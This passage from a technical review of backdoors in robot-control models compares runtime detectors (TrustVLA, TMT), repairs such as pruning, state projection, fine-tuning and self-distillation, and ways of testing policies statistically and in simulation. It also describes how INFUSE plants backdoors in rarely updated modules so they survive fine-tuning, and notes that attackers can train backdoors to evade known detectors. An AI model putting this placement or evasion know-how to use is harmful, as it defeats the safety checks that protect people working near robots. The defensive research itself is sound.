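On clean images, the uncertainty varies across the scene. With BadVLA and INFUSE triggers, it becomes low and almost uniform in the later layers. Fu, Guo and colleagues suggest that the trigger adds the same component to many tokens, which masks the differences between them. The monitor combines five statistics of the uncertainty and evidence into one score. The normal range and alarm threshold are set from clean rollouts alone.

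When the score exceeds the threshold, TrustVLA looks for the cause in the image:

1. It picks out image tokens that receive more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole.
2. It forms small regions around these tokens, each covering at most 16 of the 256 image tokens, or about 6% of the image.
3. It masks one region at a time and calculates the score again.
4. If masking a region brings the score back below the threshold, it fills that region in from the surrounding image and gives the repaired image to the policy.
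5. If no region passes, it reports a problem that it can't repair, so that the robot can stop.

The masking test matters because policies also attend to harmless objects. In a separate test with BadVLA triggers, choosing the region by attention alone restored an average success rate of 74.0%, compared with 88.4% for the full search.

The main experiment ran 500 rollouts with the trigger and 500 without for each attack on each suite. As in *SilentDrift*, the attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction by which the trigger lowers the policy's success rate. On the Long suite, the defended policy succeeded in 92.8% of rollouts without the trigger and 84.0% with it, so the ASR is (92.8 − 84.0)/92.8 = 9.5%. Averaged over the four suites, TrustVLA reduced BadVLA's ASR from 100% to 7.0% and INFUSE's from 100% to 2.2%. Compressing the images or adding noise to them left both at 100%.

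The monitor detected 1,989 of 2,000 rollouts with the BadVLA trigger and all 2,000 with the INFUSE trigger. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for either attack. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from the choice of region or the repair. When the researchers supplied the trigger's true location, average success under BadVLA rose from 90.2% to 96.1%.

Detecting these two attacks may not require such a specialised score. In a smaller test on recorded activations, with 40 clean examples for calibration, TrustVLA's score and a generic measure of distance from normal data both detected every triggered case. They wrongly flagged 2.5% and 3.0% of clean cases, respectively. With only five clean examples for calibration, those rates rose to 17.2% and 37.0%. TrustVLA's main advantage over a generic detector is that it can find the trigger and let the robot continue.

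Checking a clean image with TrustVLA usually added less than 21 milliseconds to a policy call of a little over 100 milliseconds. TrustVLA also reduced the attack success rate on π0.5 from at least 99% to between 0.44% and 24.06%, depending on the suite. On a real arm, a purple block served as the trigger in two tasks with 30 rollouts each. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy succeeded 17 times in one task and 28 times in the other. With the trigger, it succeeded once in each task. With both the trigger and TrustVLA, it succeeded 15 and 24 times. The real-arm results do not include a false-alarm rate.

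### TMT: learning what normal processing looks like

*TMT* combines two models of normal behaviour, both trained on rollouts without a trigger. The first learns which sets of tokens normally enter the main part of the policy. It takes the current tokens and the average of the tokens from the previous policy call, reconstructs the current tokens, and uses the error as its score. A large error means the input is unlike the training rollouts.

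The second model learns how activations normally change from one layer to the next. If H is the set of activations at layer l and g is the model's prediction, the error for each token is:

error = ‖g(H_l) − (H_{l+1} − H_l)/σ_l‖²

Here σ_l is a fixed scale that makes changes at different layers comparable. The score averages the largest token errors at one chosen layer. TMT raises an alarm if either model's score exceeds its threshold.

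The researchers trained the detector on three of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Long suite and tested it on the other seven, using OpenVLA-OFT policies with three different backdoors. They also adapted detectors from other fields. STRIP alters each input in several ways and treats a prediction that stays unusually stable as suspicious. FIPER and ReDiffuser detect unfamiliar observations, and FIPER also measures uncertainty about the next actions. Deep SVDD measures how far activations are from the centre of normal ones.

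In the table, the first number is the share of triggered rollouts that a detector flagged. The second is the false-rejection rate (FRR), the share of trigger-free rollouts with at least one alarm.

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 22.57% / 0.00% | 4.00% / 0.00% | 0.80% / 2.00% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.00% / 43.71% | 42.86% / 42.86% | 20.00% / 16.80% |
| ReDiffuser | 100.00% / 4.00% | 15.14% / 0.29% | 22.80% / 0.00% |
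| FIPER | 0.00% / 1.71% | 5.14% / 1.14% | 26.00% / 0.00% |
| TrustVLA | 100.00% / 0.57% | 18.00% / 50.86% | 0.40% / 0.40% |
| TMT | 100.00% / 0.57% | 83.43% / 8.57% | 73.60% / 0.00% |

Of the three attacks, BadVLA seems the easiest to detect from activations, probably because its training, unlike that of GoBA and DropVLA, deliberately separates the features of triggered and clean images. A robot under GoBA also makes a normal-looking movement, but with the wrong object. TrustVLA's good results on BadVLA therefore do not extend to GoBA and DropVLA. TrustVLA detected only 18.6% of GoBA rollouts even with clean examples from every task, so unfamiliar tasks are not the main reason for the difference.

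New tasks make detection harder in general. Deep SVDD flagged exactly three sevenths of the GoBA rollouts both with and without the trigger, as it would if it rejected every rollout of three of the seven new tasks and ignored the trigger. STRIP had an AUC of 0.940 on GoBA but detected only 4% of the triggered rollouts. It scored most triggered rollouts above most clean ones, but the threshold set on the familiar tasks was too high for the new ones.

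TMT does better on new tasks, but its second model relies on more than the normal rollouts it was trained on. It also needs an earlier incident on a familiar task to determine which layer to monitor. The first model must flag a rollout as suspicious, and a statistical check on the layer errors must confirm it. TMT then selects the layer with the largest deviation and monitors it in later rollouts. The detection rates on new tasks therefore apply to a detector that has already encountered the attack once.

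Most of TMT's success on new tasks depends on this layer. On those tasks, the first model alone detected 0.57% of rollouts triggered by GoBA, and the second detected 83.43%. On tasks from the training set, the first model alone detected 95.4%, so TMT could often catch the first incident there. If the trigger first appeared during a new task, the published results suggest that TMT would probably miss GoBA.

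An alarm can also come too late. Among rollouts with an alarm after the trigger appeared, the average delay was 0.28 policy calls for GoBA and 5.68 for DropVLA. If the policy executes eight steps per call at 20 steps per second, 5.68 calls take about 2.3 seconds. In the original DropVLA experiments, the gripper usually opened within 0.05 seconds of the trigger. TMT may therefore detect many DropVLA attacks only after the robot has dropped the object.

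The researchers also tested TMT on a real arm with a GoBA backdoor. They trained TMT on two tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. Both TMT and RND, a simple detector of unfamiliar robot states, detected every triggered rollout without a false alarm. RND had caught only 0.57% of GoBA rollouts in simulation, so the physical test was evidently easier and can't confirm the advantage TMT showed in simulation.

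### False alarms when triggers are rare

A detector's FRR can look small and still make most of its alarms false. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 rollouts and the trigger appears in one of them. With TMT's results for GoBA on new tasks, the expected numbers are:

false alarms = 999 × 0.0857 ≈ 86

correct alarms = 1 × 0.8343 ≈ 0.83

The operator would therefore get about 86 false alarms and at most one correct one. At 200 rollouts a day, a robot would stop for about 17 false alarms.

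On familiar tasks, TMT detected 95.4% of GoBA rollouts with an FRR of 0.6%. In 1,000 rollouts with one real trigger, this would produce about six false alarms, and about 14% of alarms would be correct. Collecting trigger-free rollouts of every task the robot will perform is therefore worth the effort because it reduces false alarms, though it makes little difference to the chance of catching the real trigger.

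A detector with an observed false-alarm rate of 0% may still raise false alarms. The published percentages for DropVLA are consistent with a test of 250 trigger-free rollouts. With no false alarms in 250 rollouts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence. For TrustVLA's 2,000 clean rollouts, the limit is about 0.15%, but only for scenes like those in the test.

We don't know how often triggers occur in practice, and most checkpoints may contain no backdoor. Every alarm on a clean checkpoint is false, so a detector's usefulness depends on how disruptive the response is. Operators may accept many short pauses a day to look at the scene, but not many emergency stops that each ruin a batch of products. TrustVLA's masking test can make the response less disruptive by pointing the operator to a particular object.

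### Which backdoors the results cover

TrustVLA is designed for triggers that occupy a small, separate part of the image. If the trigger is a colour filter over the whole scene, a word in the instruction or a property of the object the robot has to pick up, TrustVLA is expected at best to raise an alarm and stop the robot, not to repair the image. TMT's design is less restricted because it doesn't need to locate the trigger, but its tests used only four triggers: a white patch, a box, an eggplant, and a red dot combined with a word.

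A backdoor trigger can be a set of ordinary conditions that rarely occur together, as *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes. The arm configuration in *State Backdoor* could work similarly, since each joint angle may be normal on its own. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would probably miss such triggers, although the policy's activations might still reveal the change in behaviour.

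The evidence for VLA policies comes from tests on four attacks: BadVLA, INFUSE, GoBA and DropVLA. Neither study tested BackdoorVLA or SilentDrift, whose small errors might be harder to notice. An attacker who knows which detector is in use can also train a backdoor to avoid it, so results on existing attacks may overstate the protection a detector provides.

*TMT* also describes its comparison as post hoc, so the results it reports may have influenced the choice of detector or thresholds. It uses its own adaptations of all the competing methods, including TrustVLA, and another team might have obtained better results from them. A stronger test would fix every setting in advance, then use new tasks and a backdoor that the detector has never encountered.

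## Can a backdoor be removed without full retraining?

A user who suspects a backdoor can discard the checkpoint, but then has to find or train another policy. A repair is meant to remove the policy's response to the trigger while keeping everything else it has learned. Low attack success alone does not show that a repair worked, because a repair that leaves the policy unable to do anything also removes the backdoor.

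The known repairs differ in what the user has to have:

| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Also needs | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning by weight size | No | Nothing | Yes |
| Pruning by activation | Yes | Clean inputs | Yes |
| State projection | No | States from trigger-free rollouts | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | Clean trajectories | Yes |
| Self-distillation | Yes | Matching scenes with and without the trigger | Yes |

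### Repairs tested on TrojanTO

Dai and colleagues tried the first four on Decision Transformers they had backdoored with TrojanTO. They used one training seed and the boundary target action, which is the easiest to plant. The attack success rate (ASR) was 1.000 before pruning or projection. The table shows some of their results. The figures for pruning and projection combine Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, while those for fine-tuning cover only HalfCheetah.

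| Repair | Setting | ASR after | BTP before | BTP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning by weight size | 2% of neurons | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.804 |
| Pruning by weight size | 20% of neurons | 1.000 | 0.802 | 0.290 |
| Pruning by activation | 2% of neurons | 0.667 | 0.882 | 0.760 |
| Pruning by activation | 20% of neurons | 0.333 | 0.723 | 0.379 |
| State projection | 10 clean trajectories, 8 directions | 0.000 | 0.882 | 0.050 |
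| State projection | 100 clean trajectories, 10 directions | 0.188 | 0.799 | 0.161 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 clean trajectories | 0.040 | – | 0.917 |

Benign task performance (BTP) before the repair ranged from 0.628 to 0.916 across all the repair settings, even though these settings can't affect a policy that hasn't been repaired yet. Differences of a few hundredths therefore mean little, but the large losses are clear.

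Pruning removes neurons from a trained network. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights never weakened the attack, even when 20% were removed. The other version removes the neurons whose activations differ most between clean and triggered inputs, so the defender needs the trigger. Even with that advantage, it left an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.333 and roughly halved normal performance. Averages of 0.667 and 0.333 would result if pruning had disabled the backdoor completely on one or two of the three tasks, respectively, and left it intact on the others.

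Performance may have dropped because these small networks have few spare neurons, since pruning by weight size did similar damage. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor and normal behaviour share the same neurons.

### Projecting states onto a safe subspace

State projection leaves the policy alone and filters its input. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

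1. Run the policy where no trigger can be present, and record the states.
2. Find the directions in which these states vary most, and keep the top d of the D directions. Together they form the "safe subspace".
3. At run time, remove the part of each state that lies outside this subspace before the policy receives it.

Suppose a robot's state consists of three readings, and the third is always 0 in normal operation. A trigger changes the state from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 2, 5). Projecting the state onto the first two directions restores (3, 2, 0), so the backdoor stays inactive. If the trigger instead changes the second reading from 2 to 4, the projection leaves (3, 4, 0) unchanged and the trigger still reaches the policy.

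The theorem limits how much return the filtered policy can lose when triggers are present, compared with the best possible policy in a clean environment. With high probability, given enough clean states:

return lost ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

Each λ is the variance of clean states along one discarded direction, so the square root measures how much of a normal state the projection removes. L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities can change as the state changes, and γ is the discount factor. The last term, ε, comes from estimating the safe subspace from only n clean samples, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

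The proof splits the lost return into three parts. The first is the loss from projecting clean states, which gives the square-root term. The second is the effect of the trigger f after a perfect projection. If the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions, this effect is zero, because Proj(s + f) = Proj(s) + Proj(f) and Proj(f) = 0. The third is the estimation error.

The guarantee therefore depends on the attacker using only directions that the user discards. It also requires the policy to respond smoothly to changes in the state, and clean states to stay within a fixed range along the discarded directions. Even then, the bound can be too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100, while the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The bound then rules out losing the entire return only if L times the square-root term is below 0.01.

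Bharti and colleagues found that the method worked well on two Atari games. In Boxing, the trigger was a byte of game memory that is always zero in normal play, which fits the assumption exactly. In Breakout, it was a white square in a corner of the screen. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) builds on the same projection to protect controllers in mobile-phone networks and adds a step that detects triggers.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* reports that a less conspicuous trigger defeated the projection method. The trigger was a missing tile in Breakout's wall, in a position that the game's rules make practically impossible. It looks like ordinary play, so it survived the projection, and the agent's score did not recover. The procedure also took several days, longer than training the agent. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of state dimensions,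 which is a serious problem for images but trivial for a robot with 17 readings.

### Why projection ruined the Decision Transformers

Dai and colleagues suggest that the safe-subspace assumption probably fails in continuous state spaces. That can't be the whole explanation, because the theorem already assumes continuous states, with discrete actions. The theorem also covers policies that use only the current state, whereas a Decision Transformer uses a history.

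TrojanTO violates the assumption that triggers lie outside the safe subspace. Its trigger alters three sensor readings that vary in normal operation, so part of it can lie inside that subspace. With ten directions kept, the trigger sometimes worked, with an attack success rate (ASR) between 0.093 and 0.333.

But that violation cannot explain the loss of normal performance, since BTP is measured without a trigger. The square-root term is the likelier cause, because a direction with little variance can still matter for control. For example, a walking robot's tilt may vary little because the policy keeps correcting it. If the filter removes the tilt reading, the policy can no longer correct the tilt, and the robot falls.

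The results support this explanation. BTP never exceeded 0.161, and it stayed between 0.010 and 0.049 even with all the available clean trajectories, so a shortage of clean data did not cause the low BTP. The near-zero ASR is weak evidence that the projection removed the trigger, because a policy this badly damaged may rarely produce the target action for any input. A user could at least discover the damage before deployment, without needing the trigger, by running the filtered policy on clean tasks.

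### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning was the only repair that suppressed TrojanTO and kept most of the policy's performance. Dai and colleagues trained the policy further on ten clean trajectories for 10% of the original training steps. On HalfCheetah, the ASR fell to 0.040 and the BTP was 0.917.

The backdoor had not disappeared completely. When the trigger was present, the policy's output was still close to the target action, though usually outside the tolerance for a successful attack. Suppose the target is 1.0, the tolerance is 0.1, and a clean policy would output 0.2. If the repaired policy outputs 0.85, the attack counts as a failure, even though the trigger still moves the action by 0.65. Measuring the distance between the triggered and untriggered actions would detect this remaining effect.

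The result also comes from one task, one seed and one target action. The task was HalfCheetah, where TrojanTO worked best, and the backdoor may not be as easy to remove on the other tasks.

### INFUSE: a backdoor that survives fine-tuning

Users of VLA models often fine-tune a downloaded base model for their own robot, which might remove a backdoor by accident. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents INFUSE, an attack designed to make the backdoor survive this fine-tuning. The attacker controls the base model before its release but has no access to the user's data or fine-tuning.

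The attacker first fine-tunes a clean model on several tasks and measures how much each module changes. One of the three measures is:

drift = average over the module's weights of |θ_after − θ_before| · √F

Here θ is a weight and F is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, so changes to influential weights count for more. The other two measures are the plain average change in the weights and the change in the module's activations on the same inputs.

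In OpenVLA-OFT, the vision encoders, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the network that outputs actions and the module that takes in the arm's own state. The attacker freezes the modules that change a lot and plants the backdoor in the stable ones. The training data combine clean demonstrations with others that pair an object, such as a blue mug, with malicious actions.

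The backdoor survives clean fine-tuning because the user's data contain no trigger, so the loss never penalises the malicious response. That response weakens only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights that produce it, and those weights hardly change in the stable modules.

The next table shows average percentages after clean fine-tuning. As in *BadVLA*, the ASR combines how much success the policy loses when the trigger is present with how much it keeps when the trigger is absent.

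| Policy and tests | BadVLA, ASR | INFUSE, ASR | INFUSE, success without trigger | Clean policy, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 31.7 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 45.2 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 96.8 |
| SpatialVLA, four simulated tasks | 39.4 | 91.7 | 40.8 | 42.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 36.6 | 79.8 | 28.3 | 29.3 |

Clean fine-tuning sharply reduced BadVLA's attack success rate, which was close to 100% in the original experiments, but INFUSE's stayed high. The last two rows are weaker evidence than the LIBERO results because even the clean policies failed most of their attempts.

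In OpenVLA, how well a backdoor survived fine-tuning depended on where it was placed, which supports the explanation. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate averaged 95.3% for a backdoor in the stable modules, 42.2% for one spread over the whole model, and 10.8% for one in the modules that change most.

However, the attack success rate (ASR) counts failed tasks, so it does not measure whether the robot still makes the exact movement the attacker intended. In one example from Zhou, Wei and colleagues, the hand's path with the trigger present returned partway to normal after fine-tuning.

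Another repair resets the weights of suspicious modules. In one test, resetting 20% of the modules reduced the attack success rate only to 90.4%. A similar reset in the TrustVLA experiments weakened INFUSE more, so the exact effect is uncertain. Resetting also requires weights from before the attack. If the user has only the poisoned base model, resetting to it restores the poisoned weights.

### Why the two fine-tuning results differ

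Fine-tuning nearly removed TrojanTO's backdoor but left INFUSE's largely in place. One reason is that INFUSE places its backdoor where it should survive later training, while TrojanTO's training objective includes nothing for that purpose. The closest comparison within the INFUSE experiments is a backdoor spread over the whole model, which lost more than half its effect after fine-tuning.

The two success rates also measure different things. TrojanTO succeeds only if the policy outputs one exact action, so a moderate shift in the output counts as a repair. INFUSE succeeds if the robot fails its task, which may still happen after a similar shift. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a small policy on the task it already performed, while Zhou, Wei and colleagues adapted large base models to new tasks. Neither study tested the other's combination of model and attack, so how much each difference contributed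 is unknown.

Clean fine-tuning is therefore worth trying, but a user without the trigger can't tell whether it worked. Normal performance was high both when the backdoor was almost gone and when it remained.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues suggest looking for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. But INFUSE places its backdoor in modules that also change little in clean models, so a small change alone would not identify the backdoor. A user could train those modules more strongly, though this might damage the general vision and language skills that make the base model useful. The INFUSE experiments do not include this approach.

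### Self-distillation with a known trigger

*TMT*, which also describes the runtime detector, proposes a repair for users who have the trigger. The backdoored policy still behaves well on clean scenes, so its actions there can serve as the correct actions for triggered scenes.

A frozen copy of the policy acts as the teacher, and a second copy, the student, is trained. The teacher chooses actions from the clean scene, and the software executes them both there and in a matching scene with the trigger. This produces pairs of observations with the same history of actions. The student then minimises:

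‖π_student(o, u) − π(o, u)‖² + ‖π_student(o′, u) − π(o, u)‖²

Here o is the clean observation, o′ the triggered one, u the instruction and π the teacher. The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second teaches the student to act as if the trigger were absent. This is nearly TrojanTO's objective with the clean action in place of the attacker's target. Unlike ordinary clean fine-tuning, it directly penalises the malicious response.

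The researchers tested the method on LIBERO's Long suite. The table gives success at the original tasks, in per cent.

| Backdoor | Before, no trigger | Before, trigger | After, no trigger | After, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| GoBA | 95.0 | 0.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| DropVLA | 94.0 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 95.5 |

The repair restored the success rate with the trigger present to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and lowered success without the trigger by at most 2.2 percentage points. *TMT* calls these results preliminary. They do not cover INFUSE or a real robot. Keeping two physical scenes matched while a real arm moves would be much harder than in a simulator.

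The main condition is that the user already has the trigger and can reproduce it. A runtime alarm can flag a suspicious rollout, but the user must still work out which object, mark or word caused it. The published results do not show whether a student trained on one version of a trigger resists the same object in another colour or position.

If the trigger is known, a user may also be able to avoid the backdoor's effect without changing the weights. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) deals with triggers that are sequences of actions by an opponent, and first searches for sequences that make the agent perform badly. It then uses Monte Carlo planning, which tries out possible futures in simulation, to find actions that avoid the backdoor's effect. This requires a simulation of the task, and if it models contact between a gripper and an object poorly, the planner could choose the wrong action.

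Neither self-distillation nor planning addresses a trigger the user has not found. Dai and colleagues describe an attacker who plants one backdoor during training and a second in the finished checkpoint. If a user discovers the second and trains the policy to ignore it, the policy may still respond to the first.

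## How many trials support a claim, and can simulated trials count?

A policy that succeeds in 47 of 50 rollouts has an observed success rate of 94%, but its long-run rate could be several points higher or lower. More rollouts would narrow the range, but someone has to reset the scene after each attempt on a real arm. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the feasible number at about 10 to 60 per setting. Tests of this size can reveal that a policy fails often but are too small to show that failures are rare. Simulated trials can supplement real ones, although current simulators rank policies better than they predict success rates.

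### From a count to a bound

If rollouts are independent and each fails with the same probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a good result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After 50 rollouts without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the policy fails less than about 5.8% of the time. Lowering that bound to 1% requires ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 300 rollouts, all without a failure. For n rollouts without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. When failures do occur, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing that many or fewer is 5%. A single failure in 50 rollouts raises the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%.

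The bound also applies to success rates under attack. In Lu and colleagues' sensor experiments, a real arm failed all ten attempts under each of several kinds of interference. Its true success rate under any one of them could still have been as high as 26%.

Snyder and colleagues' rule of thumb puts the two-sided 95% interval at the observed success rate plus or minus 1/√n, where n is the number of rollouts. It applies when the observed rate is between 25% and 75% and there are at least 36 rollouts. The margin is about 14 percentage points for 50 rollouts, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

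In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) used a lower bound on a policy's success rate to decide where it was good enough to deploy. The policy had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. It succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts when another red object was in view, and in 38 of 50 when none of the other objects were red. The 95% lower bounds were 3.5% and 64.1%, so a user who needs 60% success could accept the policy in the second setting but not in the first.

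Vincent and colleagues' bound is slightly tighter than Clopper-Pearson, which would give about 2.8% for 4 successes in 50. It is tighter because the method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, so two testers with the same results can get slightly different bounds. To check the method, they computed 100 bounds for each of five simulated tasks, using 40 rollouts per bound. Depending on the task, 90% to 97% of the bounds were correct, close to the intended 95%.

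Counting successes ignores how badly a rollout failed. For a continuous measure, such as the final distance from the target, a standard bound covers every possible limit at once:

true share of rollouts beyond a limit ≤ observed share + √(−ln 0.05 / 2n)

With 50 rollouts, the continuous bound adds a margin of 17 percentage points. If one rollout in 50 ended more than 5 centimetres from the target, the true share could be as high as 19%. The binomial bound is tighter, at 9.1%, but it is valid only if the tester chose the 5-centimetre limit before seeing the results. Vincent and colleagues use a somewhat tighter version of the continuous bound.

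All these calculations assume that the tester draws the starting conditions at random and that nothing else, such as daylight, changes during the test. In one experiment, Snyder and colleagues chose five starting positions for a towel and ran ten trials from each, so the result strictly applies only to those five positions.

### Comparing two policies

In another experiment, Snyder and colleagues had two policies put a carrot on a plate with a real robot arm. Octo, a transformer policy with diffusion outputs, succeeded in 68 of 100 trials, and OpenVLA succeeded in 76. They could not determine which policy was better with any of the statistical tests they tried. If the true rates were 68% and 76%, they estimate that reliably identifying the better policy would require planning for about 500 trials.

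Pairing the trials can reduce this number. The tester runs both policies from the same starting conditions and compares them only on the starts where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the results were again 68 and 76 out of 100, but with paired starts, and the policies disagreed on only 12 of them, with OpenVLA succeeding in 10 and Octo in 2. If the policies were equally good, OpenVLA would succeed in at least 10 of those 12 only about 2% of the time, so this result would be fairly strong evidence that OpenVLA is better. If they instead disagreed on 40 starts and OpenVLA succeeded in 24, the corresponding probability would be about 13%, and the result would be inconclusive.

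Pairing therefore helps most when both policies tend to fail on the same scenes. Simulators make pairing easy because they can restore a scene exactly, as with Sawada and Kasahara's 400 fixed configurations. On a real table, small differences in object placement make the match less exact. Snyder and colleagues pair results only by trial number, so their method doesn't benefit from shared scenes.

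### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a tester compares two equally good policies using a test with a 5% chance of a false claim. If the tester runs five separate batches and reports the best one, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the tester instead keeps adding trials to the same data and retesting, the chance rises more slowly because the data overlap, but it still exceeds 5%. A tester who stops as soon as the preferred policy is ahead may inflate the error this way without meaning to mislead.

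A sequential test lets the tester check the results repeatedly during the trials because its error calculation accounts for those checks. In STEP, Snyder and colleagues' method, the tester fixes the maximum number of trials and the permitted chance of a false claim in advance, and the method spreads that chance evenly over the trials. If the permitted chance is 5% and the maximum is 500 trials per policy, each step can add only 0.01 percentage points. Before the test begins, an optimisation program works out which pairs of success counts justify a decision at each step. If the counts never reach such a pair, the test ends without a conclusion.

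STEP, a sequential test, needed only 19 to 23 rollouts per policy, depending on the maximum number allowed, to distinguish two checkpoints of a towel-folding policy with success rates of 56% and 92% over 50 rollouts each. In the hardest simulated comparison, where one policy never stacked the cubes and the other did so in 3% of attempts, STEP needed 225 rollouts per policy and the next best practical method needed 329. Sequential testing therefore saves many trials when the difference is large, but 50 trials are still too few to detect a small one.

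Testing many conditions also makes false claims more likely. A tester who compares two equally good policies under 20 perturbations, with a 5% error rate for each comparison, will find one false difference on average. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps the total chance of a false claim at or below 5%, but each comparison then needs more trials.

### Searching for rare failures

Random trials are inefficient for studying rare failures because nearly all of them succeed and add little information. To show that a policy fails at most once in 10,000 rollouts, a tester would need about 30,000 rollouts without a failure, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Measuring a one-in-10,000 failure rate to within about 10% of its value would take around 100 failures, and therefore about a million rollouts.

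Guided search instead chooses each new trial using the results of earlier ones. If the arm nearly misses the cup when the camera tilts by three degrees, the tester tries four degrees next, or three degrees with dimmer light. This finds failures sooner, but the share of failed trials no longer estimates the failure rate in ordinary use. To recover that rate, the tester has to know how common each condition is:

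failure rate = sum over conditions of P(condition) × P(failure under that condition)

If a harmful camera tilt occurs in one of every 1,000 scenes and the policy fails in 40% of trials with it, the tilt contributes 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 to the overall failure rate. The tester can measure the 40% by deliberately tilting the camera in a few dozen trials. The 0.001 has to come from workplace records, and no such record exists for an attack because the attacker decides when it happens.

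### Predicting failures from edited images

Predictive red teaming looks for harmful conditions before anyone sets them up on a robot. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, built a system called RoboART that works in four steps:

1. An image editor alters photographs from the start of ordinary rollouts, for example by adding a person beside the table. A vision-language model picks the best of four edits or rejects them all.
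2. The policy's own encoder turns each edited image into a feature vector.
3. The system measures how far this vector is from those of the most similar normal images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it flags the image as unusual.
4. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that it does not flag.

If the policy usually succeeds in 65% of rollouts, the system sets the threshold to flag about 35% of normal images. If it then flags 80 of 100 images with blue lighting, it predicts a 20% success rate under blue light. The method needs access to the policy's activations but never runs the policy on the altered scene.

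Majumdar and colleagues compared the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real arm, covering twelve changes and two diffusion policies for grasping. The rank correlation between predicted and real success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points. Some predictions would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference.

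Majumdar and colleagues describe the errors as roughly within the noise of the real measurements, which used a little over 20 trials per condition. That is plausible for the first policy. With 20 trials, chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points, so the second policy's 19-point error probably includes real mistakes by the predictor.

The method also can't detect changes that don't show in an image, such as a heavier object. Editing the lighting doesn't move the shadows, and the overhead and wrist cameras may show inconsistent versions of an added object. Because RoboART examines only the first image, it would miss a difficulty that arises halfway through a task. Its predictions are more useful for choosing which real trials to run than for replacing those trials.

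### Simulators matched to a real robot

A simulator can run the whole task, but a policy trained on real images may fail there only because the simulated images look artificial. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, tried to remove the differences that matter most without copying the real room in full. Their simulator, SIMPLER, places a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and applies real colours and textures to the objects and the arm. To match the movement, they replayed recorded commands and adjusted the simulated joints until the simulated hand followed nearly the same path as the real hand.

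Visually matching only part of a simulated scene to the real one could widen the gap between real and simulated success. For three policies opening and closing drawers, the gap averaged 27.2 percentage points with no visual matching, 32.8 points when the drawer and arm matched but the background did not, and 13.6 points when all three matched. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that inconsistent parts of a scene disrupt the policies.

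SIMPLER also used simulation to predict a weakness before testing for it on the real robot. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded with one simulated arm texture but succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with another. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the arm's appearance than a second policy, RT-1-X.

The photographed background works only with fixed cameras, whereas many recent policies use a camera on the robot's moving wrist. *POLARIS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that SIMPLER's results correlate poorly with real performance for recent generalist policies. The POLARIS system reconstructs a room in 3D from a few minutes of video, so it can render the view from any camera. Building a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

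To get reliable results, Jain and colleagues first fine-tune each policy briefly on simulated demonstrations. The checkpoint tested in simulation therefore differs slightly from the one that will run on the robot. Since fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, the fine-tuned copy could pass a security test that the original checkpoint would fail.

### Video models as simulators

A video world model generates the images that a robot's cameras would record if the robot made given movements. The policy chooses its actions from these images, and the model generates the next images from those actions, without a physics engine. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. It compares eight versions of one Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, using 80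 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged success from eight-second videos.

The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. The team then edited the starting images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, and rebuilt these scenes on real tables. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new target object would reduce performance the most and extra toys the least. The videos also showed why some attempts failed. When told to pick up a pink brush, the policy reached for a familiar banana instead. The study included more than 1,600 real trials.

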